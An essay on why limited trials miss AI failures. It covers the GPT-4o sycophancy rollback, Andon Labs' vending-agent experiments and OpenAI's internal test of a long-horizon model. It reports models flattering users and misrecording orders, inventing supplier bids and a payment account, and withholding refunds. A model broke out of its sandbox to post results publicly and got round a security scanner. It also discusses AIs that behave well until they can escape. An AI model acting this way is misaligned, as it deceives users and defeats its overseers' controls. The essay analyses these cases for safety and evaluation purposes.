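If each of n cases independently has a small probability p of causing a harm, the chance of seeing no harm in the trial is about e^(−np). This chance falls to 5% when p is about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. So if a harm doesn't occur in n cases, its rate is below about 3/n with 95% confidence, since a higher rate would produce a trial with no harm less than 5% of the time. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

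Suppose a company tests a new chatbot on 30,000 people for a month, and its medical advice puts none of them in hospital. The rule of three gives an upper limit of 1 in 10,000 on the rate of such cases. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* put the number of people using ChatGPT each week at 500 million in April 2025. At that scale, a rate of 1 in 10,000 would put 50,000 people in hospital. A rate of 1 in 100,000 would put 5,000 people in hospital, and the trial would still have had a 74% chance of finding no cases. To bring the limit down to 1 in 10 million, the company would need to test 30 million people and find no cases, and that is too many people for a limited trial.

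The rule also assumes that the company would notice every case and could tell what caused it. Suppose that 1 in 10,000 people go to hospital with the same illness every month even without the new chatbot, and that the new chatbot doubles the risk. A month-long randomised comparison with 30,000 people in each group would produce about three cases with the old chatbot and six with the new one, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Each group would need about 235,000 people to give the company an 80% chance of detecting the doubling.

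### An update that users liked

A trial can also measure the wrong thing, even with plenty of users. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes an update to GPT-4o, one of the models in ChatGPT. Results from offline tests, which don't involve real users, generally looked good, and an A/B test with a small number of users suggested that they liked the new version. OpenAI began the release on 24 April 2025 and completed it the next day.

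The new version turned out to be sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. By Sunday, OpenAI could see that something was wrong, and it changed the model's instructions. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

The A/B test had measured thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, preferences between pairs of replies, and how much people used the model. These measures of approval stood in for the outcome that mattered, whether the replies were good for the people who read them. A larger test would have measured approval more precisely, but people can approve of replies that are bad for them. Someone who wants to quit a job in anger, for example, may give a thumbs-up to a reply that encourages it and months later regret quitting.

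The update had added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the model's training rewards, so the model had been partly trained to raise one of the quantities that the A/B test measured. This made approval an even worse guide than usual. OpenAI believes that adding the ratings, together with other changes, weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. In its first statement about the withdrawal, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*, the company admitted that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback". The Decoder's *OpenAI's drive to make ChatGPT more agreeable left it validating user delusions*, which summarises a New York Times investigation, reports that the new version did well in A/B tests because users returned to it more often.

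Before the release, some of OpenAI's expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off. The company had no specific test for sycophancy and released the update because of positive signals from users, a decision it later called wrong. The testers' method was much cruder than a randomised comparison, but they read the replies themselves instead of measuring users' reactions. When an overseer can't measure the outcome it cares about, running the model and reading its replies may be more useful than a trial with real users. OpenAI has since committed to letting such concerns block a release even when the A/B tests look good.

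### A simulated shop and a real one

Andon Labs, the company that ran a shop with Anthropic, has tested similar agents in a simulation and in real businesses. *Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025) gave each agent $500 and a simulated vending machine with a $2 daily fee. GPT-4o wrote the suppliers' emails using information about real wholesalers. A formula calculated customers' purchases from prices, the weather, the day of the week, the range of products and some random variation. The best model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, finished with an average of $2,218 over five runs, while one person who tried the task finished with $844. But the model's worst run ended with $476. In one run it acted as if its orders had arrived when they had not, decided to close the business and tried to report the daily fee to the FBI.

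Backlund explained in Latent Space's *Reality* that the first version of the real shop, Project Vend, used almost the same code as the simulation, with the simulated parts swapped out. The agent ran on a newer model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, and its customers were Anthropic employees. The shop lost money. Anthropic reports that employees talked the agent into discounts and free items, and that it sold metal cubes for less than it paid for them. For a time it told customers to send money to an account it had made up. After a customer questioned the discounts, it announced a plan to end them, but started offering them again within days.

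Vending-Bench could not have revealed how easily customers could talk the agent into lowering its prices, because it simulated customers with a formula that had no way to request discounts. Running the simulation more often or improving its sales figures would not have helped. Andon Labs had expected the agent to study which snacks sold best, but customers used the office messaging system to order unusual items, which nobody had planned for. The simulation did give some warning that agents could lose touch with their situation over long periods, as the real shop's agent did when it claimed that it would deliver products in person, wearing a blue blazer and a red tie.

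By August 2025, Andon Labs had seven real machines with more than 500 users. Its *Safety Report August 2025* (2025) found that no agent had made a meaningful profit, although staff regularly intervened. One agent sold $50,000 of store credit for $1,000. In another case, people copied an employee's profile and persuaded an agent to sell MacBooks for $5 each, but no order went out because a person still had to approve purchases. This safeguard made the trial less dangerous, but it also means the losses don't show what an unsupervised agent would have lost. At most machines, customers typically tried to trick the agent several times a day, which helps to find weaknesses but may not resemble an ordinary shop.

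In December 2025, Anthropic reported that weeks with losses had largely disappeared in the shop's second phase, though customers could still manipulate the agent. By then, Anthropic and Andon Labs had introduced newer models, better tools, new instructions and other agents, including one that acted as chief executive. Employees had also begun to tire of pressing for discounts. With so many changes, nobody can tell from the shop's accounts how much each one helped. A randomised comparison would have needed many similar shops.

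Andon Labs has since moved on to harder businesses. Petersson (2026), in a talk also called *Vending-Bench*, described a café in Stockholm that seemed to do better after GPT-5.5 replaced Gemini 3.1 Pro as its manager. But Gemini had managed the café during the publicity around its opening, so the two models faced different conditions. GPT-5.5 defended the café's opening hours by noting that it made no sales outside them, but the café had never been open at other times. Overseers can make the same mistake if they treat a trial as evidence about situations it didn't include.

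Andon Labs copies an agent's real history up to a chosen moment and continues from there in a simulation, so it can run repeated trials of a single real event. At one of its radio stations, an agent running on Gemini played a song strongly associated with Nazi marches when somebody requested it. The company then repeated the request 25 times with each of several models. Grok 4.3 played the song more than 90% of the time and Gemini 3.5 Flash about half the time, while Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 never did. By the rule of three, a model that refuses 25 times out of 25 could still comply up to about 12% of the time. The simulations also can't show how real listeners would have reacted.

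Epoch AI notes that Vending-Bench 2 improves the simulation with lessons from the real shops. The simulation can also reveal misconduct without harming anyone. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* reports that Claude Opus 5 finished a competitive version with a record average of $11,182. It invented supplier bids, broke agreements with rival agents and ignored complaints that should have led to refunds. The same model might behave differently with real customers. Petersson described another model, Fable, that considered withholding a refund because the customer was simulated and nobody would be hurt.

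### Failures during long tasks

A company can also begin a trial with its own staff. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 2026) describes limited internal use of a model that can work alone for very long periods. OpenAI monitored this use and found unwanted behaviour that its pre-deployment tests had missed.

In one case, the model worked on a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. Its instructions were to post its results only to the company's internal messaging system, but under the contest's rules, entrants were to post theirs on GitHub, a public website for code. The model spent an hour finding a weakness in its sandbox and then posted its results on GitHub. Earlier models had given up on this part of the task. In another case, the model got around a security scanner that had blocked it. Each step in a case like this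 can look acceptable, so a safeguard that checks one action at a time may miss what the steps do together.

OpenAI paused internal access to the model. It built new tests from the incidents, trained the model to remember its instructions better during long tasks, and added a monitor that reads the whole trajectory and can pause a session. It also made sessions easier for users to inspect. When the company replayed a small set of situations where the model had misbehaved, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions and missed only minor ones. OpenAI then restored limited access.

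Several weeks later, OpenAI had seen no serious attempt to get around the safeguards. That is encouraging, but OpenAI doesn't give the number of sessions, so outsiders can't use the rule of three to estimate an upper limit on the rate of such attempts. The replays also reconstructed the original situations imperfectly, and the model didn't always attempt the same misbehaviour again.

### When trials mislead

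Some effects take longer to appear than a trial lasts. The furniture maker might judge its new agent after a month, when the hinges have arrived on time but haven't had time to rust. A company that replaces its chatbot every two months can't give each version a six-month trial before releasing the next. It could keep following people who used an earlier version, but millions of people might experience a slow harm before the company learned about it.

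Other effects appear only at scale, as when Waymo's cars overwhelmed the staff who answered their requests during a power cut. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s office launched an AI-run vending machine*, describes a smaller example, in which about 25 journalists at Fortune asked an Andon Labs agent to buy supplies for a conference. A trial with one customer would probably have gone well, but with dozens of requests at once, the agent lost track of several orders and recorded items as bought when they weren't. It then ordered everything the night before the event, and the supplies only just arrived in time.

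A trial can also affect people outside the group that uses the new system. Suppose 200 furniture makers want the same hinges, but suppliers have enough for only 100 of them. In a randomised comparison, 100 companies use a new agent that replies faster, and 70 of them get their hinges, compared with 30 of the other 100. The new agent appears to raise the chance of success from 30% to 70%. But if all 200 companies adopt it, half of them will still go without, as before. The agent helped its users in the trial by taking hinges from the comparison group. Randomising whole markets instead of individual companies would reveal this, but it would take many separate markets.

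Some effects of a trial remain after it ends. OpenAI quickly closed its model's GitHub post, but other contestants had already seen the method and used it in their own entries. Six later record-setting entries cited the post, including one by Claude Opus 4.7, a model from a different company. The leak did little harm, and the method was useful to those who copied it. But withdrawing the model could not have undone the leak, and the same would be true if a model had leaked a trade secret or instructions for a weapon.

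### Failures that allow no second try

OpenAI argues that gradual deployment is necessary because no fixed set of tests can anticipate every behaviour. Limited access lets a company discover a problem while few people are exposed, fix it, and turn the failure into a new test. Waiting for better evidence also has risks. Bengio and colleagues describe an "evidence dilemma" for governments, in which acting too early can entrench ineffective measures and waiting for conclusive data can leave society vulnerable. A limited trial offers some evidence without exposing everyone.

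Critics object that this approach depends on surviving the failures. In *AGI Ruin*, Yudkowsky argues that people must succeed on the first critical try with an AI capable of killing everyone, because no one would survive a failure to try again. Limiting the number of users may not contain the damage, since one copy of a sufficiently capable system might escape the trial and spread. OpenAI's model was nowhere near that dangerous, but it got out of a sandbox meant to block external access.

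Supporters of gradual deployment can reply that smaller failures usually come first. OpenAI's model posted the results of a contest, which is less serious than posting its own weights, and the company strengthened its safeguards before giving more people access. A less capable AI that wanted to escape would probably try clumsily and get caught, which would warn developers before they built a more capable one.

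This is more reassuring if people act on the warnings quickly. Suppose each failure has a 90% chance of being small and a 10% chance of being disastrous. If the overseer fixes the underlying cause after the first small failure, the risk of disaster is 10%. If the overseer needs to see three small failures before fixing it, the risk is 27%. The GPT-4o update shows that a company can go ahead despite a warning.

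The reply is weakest for an AI that deliberately behaves well until it has a real chance to succeed. Such an AI might never fail in the relevant way on a small scale, and overseers may be unable to stage an opportunity that it would mistake for a real one. Failures by earlier models would help only if later models resembled them. OpenAI's earlier models had stopped when they reached the limits of the sandbox, so their record gave little warning that a more persistent model would break through.

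An overseer can also limit what the AI can affect, which doesn't require predicting its behaviour. The furniture maker could start its new agent on orders of $500 instead of $20,000 and have a person approve every contract. The agent might still fail in an unexpected way, but the loss would be small. This protection works only while the agent can't get around the limits, so it is least dependable for the most capable systems.
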